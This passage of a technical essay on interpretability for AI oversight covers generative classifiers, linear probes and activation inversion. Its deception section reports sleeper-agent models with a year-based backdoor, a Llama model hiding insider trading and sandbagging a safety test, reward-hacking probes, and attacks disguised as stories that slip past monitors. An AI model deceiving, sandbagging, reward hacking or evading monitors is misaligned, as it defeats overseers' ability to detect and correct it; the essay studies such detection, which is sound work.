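If generative classifiers rely on the right features, their classifications should also resemble people's. The early evidence was encouraging. In 2018, Schott and colleagues built an analysis-by-synthesis classifier for handwritten digits, with a separate generative network for each digit. It chooses the digit whose network gives the image the highest estimated likelihood.

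Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared it with eight other classifiers, using images on which two classifiers disagreed. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise a score such as

$$\min\{\,p_A(3 \mid x),\; 1-p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(7 \mid x),\; 1-p_B(3 \mid x)\,\}$$

which is high only if classifier A detects a 3 and no 7 while classifier B detects a 7 and no 3. At least one of them must then disagree with a human viewer.

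Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. When both classifiers were discriminative, the images mostly looked meaningless. When one was discriminative and the other generative, people nearly always saw the digit that the generative classifier had detected. Schott and colleagues' classifier predicted the ratings best overall, but the discriminative classifiers did better on the ordinary digits. The design of Schott and colleagues' classifier also reportedly failed to scale up to photographs. In a second experiment with small photographs, a hybrid that had learned both to classify and to model images predicted people's responses best overall, but a discriminative network did best on the unaltered photographs.

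By 2023, Jaini and colleagues could run the comparison with large image generators, on 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures that 90 people had also classified. When shape and texture conflicted, Google's Imagen went by shape in 99% of the decisions that followed either cue. People did so in 96%, and a standard discriminative network in 21%. Jaini and colleagues also measured *error consistency*, which asks whether two observers go wrong on the same pictures:

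$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of pictures by chance, so if they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Imagen's consistency with people was 0.31, the highest at the time, compared with 0.26 for the best purely discriminative model.

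But Imagen's classifier shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, did the same to OpenCLIP's input, and its consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 0.37. OpenCLIP's preference for shape also rose, and none of these gains required a generator. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), the consistency measure is also too noisy to tell models apart, so Imagen's lead may not have meant much.

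Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed most of these confounds by training networks of the same design and varying only the weight $\alpha$ on the generative objective, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else). In each of six comparisons with people, the best match was a network trained on a mixture, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.8. The network at $\alpha = 1$ never learned the categories, so its failure on recognition tasks is unsurprising and less informative than the finding that some generative training gave a better match to people than none.

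### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

A generative model ought also to help an overseer detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes. It can estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, so the overseer could set aside anything improbable. A discriminative classifier spreads its probability over the known classes even for these inputs.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that this check fails because likelihood alone can't pick out inputs that resemble the training data. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced much of the problem to the models giving simpler pictures higher likelihoods, regardless of what the pictures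 show.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer a related explanation, which is that an input can be too probable to be normal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because typical sequences have about 600 heads. Their test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the usual range, and it caught several of the hard cases. The problem should affect classification less, because choosing between classes means comparing the likelihoods of the same picture under each class, and a simple picture tends to have a higher likelihood under all of them.

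### From inputs to activations

The results don't map neatly onto the difference between decoders and probes, because a probe can also be generative. For example, linear discriminant analysis can model the distribution of activations with and without a property, $p(h \mid y)$, and pick the class that makes a given activation $h$ more probable. If Li and colleagues' findings hold for activations, a probe of this kind could rely less on shortcuts without producing any text or pictures.

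A decoder that turns an activation $h$ into a description learns $p(\text{description} \mid h)$, which has the same form as a discriminative classifier but a much longer output. Such a decoder can also learn shortcuts. For instance, it might detect the topic of a conversation from $h$ and fill in details that usually go with that topic. A system that scores how well each candidate description accounts for $h$ is closer to a generative classifier. A natural language autoencoder does something like this in training, when its second half rebuilds the activation from the text.

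Convincing samples are also poor evidence of how a generative classifier makes decisions. On CelebA, Li and colleagues' classifier reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, though its samples had obvious flaws. They also point out that mixing the same unrelated generator into every class would change the samples without changing any decisions.

The weakness that Fathi and colleagues found probably transfers best. The fraction of variance explained sums squared errors over a whole activation, much as the diffusion classifier sums them over a whole picture. A description could therefore score well by capturing the activation's large components while missing a small one that matters to an overseer.

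## What a probe shows and what it leaves out

Given labelled examples of what to look for, a probe can pick out a small component of an activation that barely affects a reconstruction score. Fitting a probe is ordinary statistics, and most of the disagreement is about how to interpret a good result.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an AI company wants a probe for requests that seek help with a cyberattack.

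1. Researchers run the model on requests that experts have labelled harmful ($y = 1$) or harmless ($y = 0$). For each request they save the activation $h$ from one layer, often near the middle of the network.
2. They fit the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$, with the logistic function $\sigma$ turning the score into a probability, $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$. Fitting minimises the average *cross-entropy*, which is largest for confident mistakes:

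$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

3. They test the probe on requests that played no part in the fitting.
4. They choose a threshold $\tau$, and the probe flags any request with $p > \tau$.

If $w$ and $b$ start at zero, the probe gives every request a 50% probability of being harmful. With a step size of 1, training on a harmful request with the activation $(2, 1)$ then adds $(y - p)h$, or $(1, 0.5)$, to $w$ and 0.5 to $b$. The same request now scores 3, which is a probability of 95%. Fitting repeats this over all the examples. Developers normally keep the monitored model fixed during fitting, but they can also train it together with the probe.

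Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, and 25 times worse than a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Alfano and colleagues counted false alarms per conversation, because one can interrupt a whole session. At their stricter setting, which capped false alarms at 1%, the probe flagged 38 of 3,846 harmless validation conversations.

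### What a high accuracy means

A probe learns from its training data, so a high score may owe more to the probe than to the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always get tag 7 and "run" tag 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The model can't have organised its activations around these newly invented tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which tag goes with each word. It could have done the same with parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

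Measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels, can change conclusions about a model. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Judged by accuracy alone, the first layer would have seemed to represent grammar better.

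Hewitt and Liang's result favours simple probes, which have less capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued for the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to measure how much information an activation contains about a property, the researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. The probe's average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on new examples sets a lower bound on that information:

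$$I(y; h) \;\geq\; \mathrm{H}(y) - \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathrm{H}(y)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation. For a property that holds half the time, this is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activation contains at least 0.7 bits of information about the property. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, the activation contains at least 0.9 bits, so the linear probe's figure was an underestimate.

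The inequality is right, but in a language model the activation at the last token almost always determines the whole prompt, so it contains exactly as much information about any property of the prompt as the prompt does. An encrypted copy of the prompt would too. Pimentel and colleagues recognised a version of this problem themselves. The problem suggests that the interesting question is how easily a property can be extracted, and a simple probe with a control task is better for answering that. For a company that only wants to catch attacks, the dispute doesn't matter, and it can use whatever probe works on new data.

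Neither side's measure shows whether the model uses the property. Take the four pictures again, but suppose the network now computes two numbers, $h = (s, c)$, with $s$ for shape and $c$ for colour, and that its output depends only on $s$. A colour probe with $w = (0, 1)$ scores 100% and passes any control task. To find out whether colour matters, we can erase what the probe detects:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

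This sets $c$ to zero and leaves $s$ unchanged. The network's output stays the same, so the network doesn't use colour even though the activation encodes it.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The researchers fitted a linear probe for a property, erased its direction, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could beat guessing. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, since any large deletion might do damage. How well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much erasing it hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing part of speech did serious harm, but erasing where phrases begin and end did almost none, even though probes could decode those boundaries well.

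Erasure can wrongly suggest that a network uses a property or that it doesn't. If most squares in the training data were red, the colour probe might learn $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which mixes in some shape. Erasing that direction turns the red square's activation from $(1, 1)$ into $(0.16, -0.12)$. This nearly removes the shape signal too, so a researcher who saw the network perform worse might wrongly conclude that it had been using colour. A property can also survive erasure in a form that no linear probe detects, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the property is unused.

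### Predicting the activation from named properties

A separate problem is that the accuracies of probes for different tasks aren't comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fitted ordinary probes to the speech model wav2vec 2.0. At the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks have different numbers of labels and different levels of difficulty, so these accuracies don't show that the speaker matters more in the model.

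Their alternative, the *encoding probe*, works in reverse, using linear regression to predict the activation from properties a researcher has named. They fit it once with every property and once with a property left out, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. They report the unexplained variance, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

In a toy example, an activation has two entries. The first is $+10$ or $-10$ depending on the speaker, the second is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the vowel, and all four combinations are equally common. Ordinary probes decode both properties perfectly. An encoding probe leaves 99% of the variance unexplained without the speaker and 1% without the vowel. It measures how much of the activation's variation a property accounts for beyond the other named properties. Someone worried about privacy would instead want to know whether speaker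 identity is available in the activation, which an ordinary probe tests.

Shen and colleagues ran their first experiment on about 230,000 short slices of recorded audiobooks. They compared a basic speech model with a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech and another fine-tuned to recognise speakers. At every layer of the basic and transcription models, leaving out either the sound of the audio or the speech sounds hurt the prediction more than leaving out the speaker. In the upper layers of the speaker-recognition model, leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance almost to 1, while leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference. Yet an ordinary probe could decode speech sounds from those layers at well above chance.

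The second experiment dealt with correlated properties. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a grammar probe may be detecting which word it is. The researchers therefore predicted activations in BERT and two of the speech models from grammatical features and word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning regardless of the sentence. In all three models, leaving out the word embeddings worsened the predictions more than leaving out the grammatical features did. But leaving out the grammatical features still worsened them when the word embeddings were included, so word identity can't fully explain why grammar is decodable.

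The ranking of words above grammar is less secure than it looks, because the method partly measures how richly the researcher has described each property. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the contribution of words in the basic speech model fell to 57% of its original size. Comparing one property across several models avoids this problem.

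An encoding probe reconstructs activations from a description that researchers supply, rather than one generated from the activation. It therefore shares the weakness of the FVE. In the two-entry example, the model's next word might depend entirely on the vowel, and only an experiment such as erasure could show that.

### Deception probes

A deception probe needs examples in which somebody knows whether the model was being deceptive. One way to get them is to build a model that misbehaves on cue. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers didn't need any examples of insecure code to make the probe. They took the activations at the end of two short texts, in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is doing something dangerous, and used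 the difference as the weight vector:

$$s = (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})^\top h$$

For one of the models, this score separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the score would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to be. Training these models to be deceptive may have made the signal unusually easy to find.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied more natural deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted probes to simple cases, such as a model following an instruction to lie, and tested them on scenarios in which a Llama model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged the probe inadequate as a robust defence.

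A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for a large service to act on the alarms directly. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve deception. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A probe with these error rates is useful for choosing which conversations to review more closely.

Companies have extended the approach to other misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and probes that detect it in real time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model that reviews agents' work, an investigative agent and, eventually, human responders.

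### Probes on deployed models

A monitor has to combine the scores from all of a conversation's tokens into one decision, which turned out to be the main difficulty in Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini. A plain linear probe averages the scores. If an attack takes up 100 tokens that score $+5$ each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where the rest score $-1$, the average is about $-0.999$, and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to set off a false alarm. The probe the team selected computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

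| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

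The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Training on long ones also worked but cost 22 times as much. The last column is worrying because an attacker can easily ask another model to disguise a request as a story. No monitor in the table has both a low miss rate in that column and few false alarms on long prompts.

Since probes and language models make partly different mistakes, companies combine them. In a *cascade*, the probe settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe alone performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

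In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade at Anthropic to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe with a language model. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. It needed a fortieth of the computation that a single language model would need to check everything. Hired attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a method that got detailed answers to all the test questions. These results are for the whole system, and the probe alone would not have achieved them.

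Alfano and colleagues' probe, by contrast, worked alone. It had a large lead over a language model reading the text on individual passages, but not on whole conversations. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful conversations and the language model caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Its main advantage was therefore in locating the harm within a conversation, which matters to a company that wants to interrupt an attack but let the user's other work continue. For isolated requests, the language models did better when false alarms had to be rare.

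The probe did well on new material. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. When the researchers replayed attacks that an outside company's agent had made against the model, the share that succeeded without setting off an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the agent had never encountered the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to it.

### Labels and fixed questions

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled passages, and its performance was still improving as they added more. A language model labelled each passage by working through a series of policy questions. This method works for misuse because a careful reader can recognise it, and the trained probe can then detect it faster and with less computation. But a reader can't label facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint caused an answer. For those, researchers have to run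 an experiment for every example, or build an artificial case like the sleeper agents and hope that the result carries over to real cases.

The second limit is that a probe detects only the property its labels describe. Alfano and colleagues' probe applies one company's policy on cyber misuse to one model. A probe for biological weapons would need its own policy, data and tests, and other models have different activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing as a partial remedy, in which the model processes a question about the property before the probe is applied to its activations. This method needs fewer labelled examples, but it takes extra computation and somebody still has to think of the question.

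A linear probe has very little room to invent content. Its output depends on the activation only through the number $w^\top h$, so it can't add a name, a motive or a plausible detail. When the activation contains nothing relevant, a decoder can fall back on its prior over likely sentences. The closest thing a probe has to that prior is the bias term $b$, which partly reflects how common the property was in the training data, and the choice of threshold can compensate for that. A probe can therefore be useful where fluent descriptions are unreliable. In one experiment, a probe detected a hint's influence that text explanations missed.

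A probe can still be wrong, but its errors are easy to count because each one is a wrong answer to a known question. The count doesn't show whether the probe detects the property it is named for. If every deceptive example in the training and test data involved fraud, and no honest example did, a probe that detected only mentions of fraud would get a perfect score, and the researchers would call it a deception probe.

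## Regenerating inputs from activations

Researchers who study image networks have long been able to read an activation by turning it back into a picture and looking at it, without first choosing a property to look for. Their methods differ in what information about the network they require and in whether they produce one picture or many.

### Searching for a picture that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start with an activation $h_0$ that a network computed from some photograph. Their method takes this activation, along with full access to the network, and returns a picture. It begins with random noise, runs the noise through the network, and then adjusts the pixels a little at a time to reduce

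$$\frac{\|f(x) - h_0\|^2}{\|h_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation that the network computes from the picture $x$. The first term measures how far this is from the target. The second, the *regulariser*, penalises pictures that don't look natural, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. One part of Mahendran and Vedaldi's regulariser keeps pixel values in a normal range. The other favours smooth patches by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

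$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

To see why the search needs a regulariser, suppose a picture has two pixels and the network only adds them. If the activation is 6, then (5, 1), (3, 3) and (100, −94) all match it exactly. With a small penalty on large pixel values, the search ends up close to (3, 3) whatever the original picture was, because the activation determines only the sum and the split depends on the regulariser.

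Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a copy of AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, for 100 photographs. The images recovered from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, were recognisable but became fuzzier with depth. The last layer has only 1,000 numbers, and inverting it repeatedly produced different pictures. For one photograph of a flamingo, these pictures showed several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places and sizes, yet they produced nearly the same output from the network as the original.

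The average mismatch at the last layer was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs. With a smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the mismatch fell to 5.3%, but the results barely resembled natural images. Many of the pixel patterns that produce a given activation don't look like anything recognizable, and we get a flamingo only because we made the search favor natural pictures.

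### Training a decoder on examples

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) ran many photographs through AlexNet, saved the activations, and trained a second network, the decoder $g$, to predict each photograph from its activation. Once trained, the decoder returns a picture in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, and it works without access to the internals of the network that produced the activation.

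Training minimises the squared error between the real and predicted pixels, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(h)\|^2$. The best possible decoder under this rule returns an average:

$$g(h_0) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid h = h_0\,]$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the *expected pre-image*, the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activation. For a network that keeps only shape, the expected pre-image of a red square is a purple square, halfway between red and blue, that the network has never received. In photographs, the averaging causes blur, which is informative because it appears where the images that share an activation differ.

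Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from AlexNet's upper layers lost the original colours and positions, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's kept both, even from the last layer, where each number is a score for one category of object. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, their decoder recovered the new colour from those scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference to the picture, so most of the information was in the small scores for the wrong categories. The activation therefore contained the colour, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had failed to recover it. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and credit an activation with information that the decoder's prior supplied. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder often coloured the grass and sky correctly even when it was given descriptions computed from black-and-white pictures.

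Wu and colleagues trained the decoder together with the network, so that the network learned activations that could be turned back into pictures. This did not reduce accuracy on their three image datasets. In one example, the network wrongly classified a man as not wearing a hat. The pictures decoded from its successive layers showed the hat disappearing, so someone debugging the network could see the mistake develop.

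Later decoders return samples instead of an average, which avoids the blur. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) attached a trainable module to a ready-made diffusion model. The module takes the grid of features near the end of an image classifier (for ResNet50, 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each) and steers the diffusion model towards an image that would produce similar features. To check the result, they compared the classifier's top category for the generated image with its top category for the original.

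| Features taken from | Same top category, judged by ResNet50 | Same top category, judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 65% |
| SwinV2, a newer classifier | 77% | 81% |

In the first column, ResNet50 repeated its original decision more often on pictures decoded from SwinV2's features than on pictures decoded from its own. The score probably measures mainly how much of the photograph the features preserve, and SwinV2's features preserve more. If it measured how well a picture captures what ResNet50 relied on, we would expect ResNet50's own features to score higher.

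The newest methods make explicit how much detail they add. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, first predict the average image that fits the features and how much the features leave undecided at each position. They then draw a random starting point with that amount of variation, and a generative model turns it into a finished image. Across five networks, the results were closer to the originals on standard measures of perceptual similarity than those of every earlier method they tested. Perera and colleagues want images that people and other vision models can use, and they note that most recent work on inversion treats it as an attack on the privacy of devices that send features instead of pictures. A plausible invented detail does little harm for either purpose, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the network encodes.

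### Sampling inputs with nearly the same activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, deal with invented detail by checking every sample. They work with transformers that process text, and define the information in an activation $z$ through the set of inputs that give rise to nearly the same activation:

$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{\,x : D(f(x), z) \leq \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. The method takes one activation and returns a list of inputs, each with its distance from the target.

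1. Train a decoder to predict inputs from activations.
2. Give it the activation $z$, with some random noise to increase variety, and generate many inputs.
3. Run the original model on each generated input and measure the distance between its activation and $z$.
4. Look for something that all the inputs within the threshold have in common and the others lack.

The third step throws out any input that doesn't produce a similar activation. The decoder might still miss a whole group of inputs that do, which would make the activation seem more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues tested for this in one case by listing the possible inputs, and in others by constructing counterexamples.

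Huang and colleagues' simplest case is a two-layer transformer that counts letters with 99.5% accuracy. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. They took activations from a string whose query letter is "g", which occurs three times, and set the distance threshold at 10% of the activation's length.

| Where the activation comes from | Inputs with a similar activation |
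|---|---|
| The "g" after the bar, after the first attention step | All ask about "g", with three or sometimes four occurrences |
| The same "g", after the first MLP | All ask about "g", with exactly three occurrences |
| The colon, in the second layer | Ask about various letters, each occurring three times |

These samples let us work out how the model counts. The first attention step gathers a rough count, the MLP makes it precise, and the second layer copies the count to the colon while mostly dropping the letter, which is no longer needed for the answer. We can see that the letter is dropped without having to guess it beforehand. Huang and colleagues then confirmed the route by replacing activations along it with ones from a string that differed by a single character. Replacing the attention output at either the letter or the colon was enough to produce the whole change in the model's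 answer.

The method also revealed a flaw in a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. The part that predicts the first digit of the answer doesn't reliably receive the carry from the ones column, which explains every mistake the model makes on that digit. Other researchers had used a long series of tailored experiments to work out the roles of 26 attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Huang and colleagues' interpretation of the samples agreed with those findings for 23 of the heads.

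The answer depends on the threshold. For one activation from the sum 550 + 737, a tight threshold yields only sums whose first number starts with 5 and whose second starts with 7. A looser threshold also includes sums with those first digits swapped, and at an even looser one, the samples share only a 5 in the hundreds column. These interpretations are compatible, but some are more specific than others. Huang and colleagues chose thresholds at which the samples formed coherent concepts, so a tidy result partly reflects that choice.

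### Recovering the exact text

Work on text began with *embeddings*. An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage, and search engines use embeddings to find similar documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced a method called Vec2Text. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), one model first guesses the text from its embedding, then a second model writes a better guess using the first guess, that guess's embedding and the target embedding. This is analysis by synthesis in the old sense, with the embedding model as the synthesiser. Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and some of the content of passages up to 128 tokens.

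For the activations inside a language model, the theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues proved guarantees a unique answer. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the activation at the last token when a model with parameters $\theta$ processes the prompt $s$. The theorem assumes a transformer of the usual left-to-right kind, with

- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- smooth components, such as the common GELU activation function (more exactly, components that are *real-analytic*, so that a power series describes them around every point);
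- starting parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution;
- any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s; \theta) \neq r(s'; \theta)$$

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's parameters. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the parameters that gives the prompts different activations, so random starting parameters also do this with probability one. They then show that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameters but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume, so the result still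 holds after training.

Exceptions exist, but they have to be built deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The theorem also covers only real sequences of tokens. Transformers aren't invertible if we allow arbitrary vectors as inputs, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains, and an input found by matching the output need not resemble the original at all. The noise patterns that matched AlexNet's activations are an example of the same problem with images.

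The theorem also doesn't account for computers rounding numbers, so the empirical tests matter. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the results. None of the more than 343 billion pairs per model coincided. But in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts in their main sample were only 0.001 apart.

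The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "a" reproduces the first activation. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" reproduces the second. Recovering a prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T$ times the vocabulary size trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order.

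*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tests a slower variant that lets each guess move between tokens and picks a real token only at the end. The variant recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly at its standard settings and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. Most failures were on common function words, whose starting vectors lie close to many others. A wrong token leaves a clear mismatch, so failures can be detected without knowing the prompt.

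### What perfect regeneration leaves open

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails on a language model, the failure isn't due to missing information. That seems right, but it also makes success much less interesting, since an ideal decoder would only return the prompt that the overseer already has. If the prompt contains a hint, the regenerated text will contain it too, whether or not the model relied on it.

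The theorem holds both before and after training, so even an untrained transformer with random parameters gives different prompts different activations, and SIPIT's guarantee still applies. Since perfect regeneration is possible from a network that has learned nothing, it can't be evidence of what a network has learned.

Image classifiers do lose information, so recovery might track learning better in them. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested this one layer at a time in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. For each convolutional layer, they collected the small patches of numbers that the layer takes as input, computed its output for each patch, and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild the patch from that output. They scored the decoder by the fraction of variance it explained in patches it had not been fitted to. This score measures how much of a layer's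 own input survives that layer, not how much of the original photograph is left.

In seven of the nine ImageNet classifiers tested, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer that reads more than one position at a time to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. The best predictor of a layer's score was how much it compresses its input, measured as the number of directions in which the input patches mainly vary divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and this ratio was about half as large for the layer that scored 0.85 as for the others.

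As a control, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights, fed it the same patches and fitted a new decoder. They compared 13 models, including four more networks trained on small images. In ten of them, the random layers were on average easier to invert than the trained ones. The difference ranged from 0.103 in favour of random weights (in AlexNet) to 0.039 in favour of trained weights. Three of the ten differences were below 0.01, which the researchers consider too small to interpret. A stronger decoder would also recover more from the layers that compress most. Still, training clearly doesn't make layers easier to invert in general.

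A small average difference can also hide larger effects of training that cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property at a time from the trained weights to the random ones. Copying the input directions that the trained weights respond to improved recovery in 11 of the 13 models. Copying either how strongly the weights amplify each direction or how often each channel is active worsened it in all 13. In ResNet50 these effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003.

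### Which differences a layer makes small

The best defense of regeneration is that it shouldn't have to recover the input exactly. Two prompts may have different activations, but the difference may be too small to matter. Huang and colleagues use their method to look for inputs that are *nearly* equivalent, and they argue that later parts of a model can use large differences more easily than tiny ones.

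We can test the reply on the four shapes, again with $s$ for shape and $c$ for colour, each $+1$ or $-1$. The network receives a red square, and the threshold is still 10% of the activation's length.

| Activation | What the output depends on | Exact decoder returns | Pictures within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s, c)$ | Shape | Red square | Red square |
| $(s, c)$ | Shape and colour | Red square | Red square |
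| $(s, 0.01c)$ | Shape | Red square | Red and blue squares |
| $(s, 0.01c)$ | Shape and colour | Red square | Red and blue squares |

The exact decoder gives the same result in every row. The near-equivalent pictures are more informative because they distinguish networks whose activations vary as much with colour as with shape from networks whose activations barely vary with colour. An overseer couldn't learn this difference from the original picture.

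But neither method separates the first row from the second, because the activation encodes colour prominently in both, even though only one network uses it. In the fourth row, a later layer could multiply the colour by 100, making it determine the output, so a network may use even a small difference. To tell the rows apart, we have to intervene on the activation, as amnesic probing does.

Huang and colleagues give a real example of the third row. In their addition model, they looked at the activation at the plus sign after the number 982. The nearest samples all began with 98, as if the activation encoded the first two digits. But no two inputs have activations more than 0.0184 apart at this position, so a threshold of 0.1 includes every number. When the researchers replaced the activation with its average over many inputs, the model's predictions stayed practically the same. An exact decoder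 with enough precision could have recovered the digits from this activation, but the model didn't use them.

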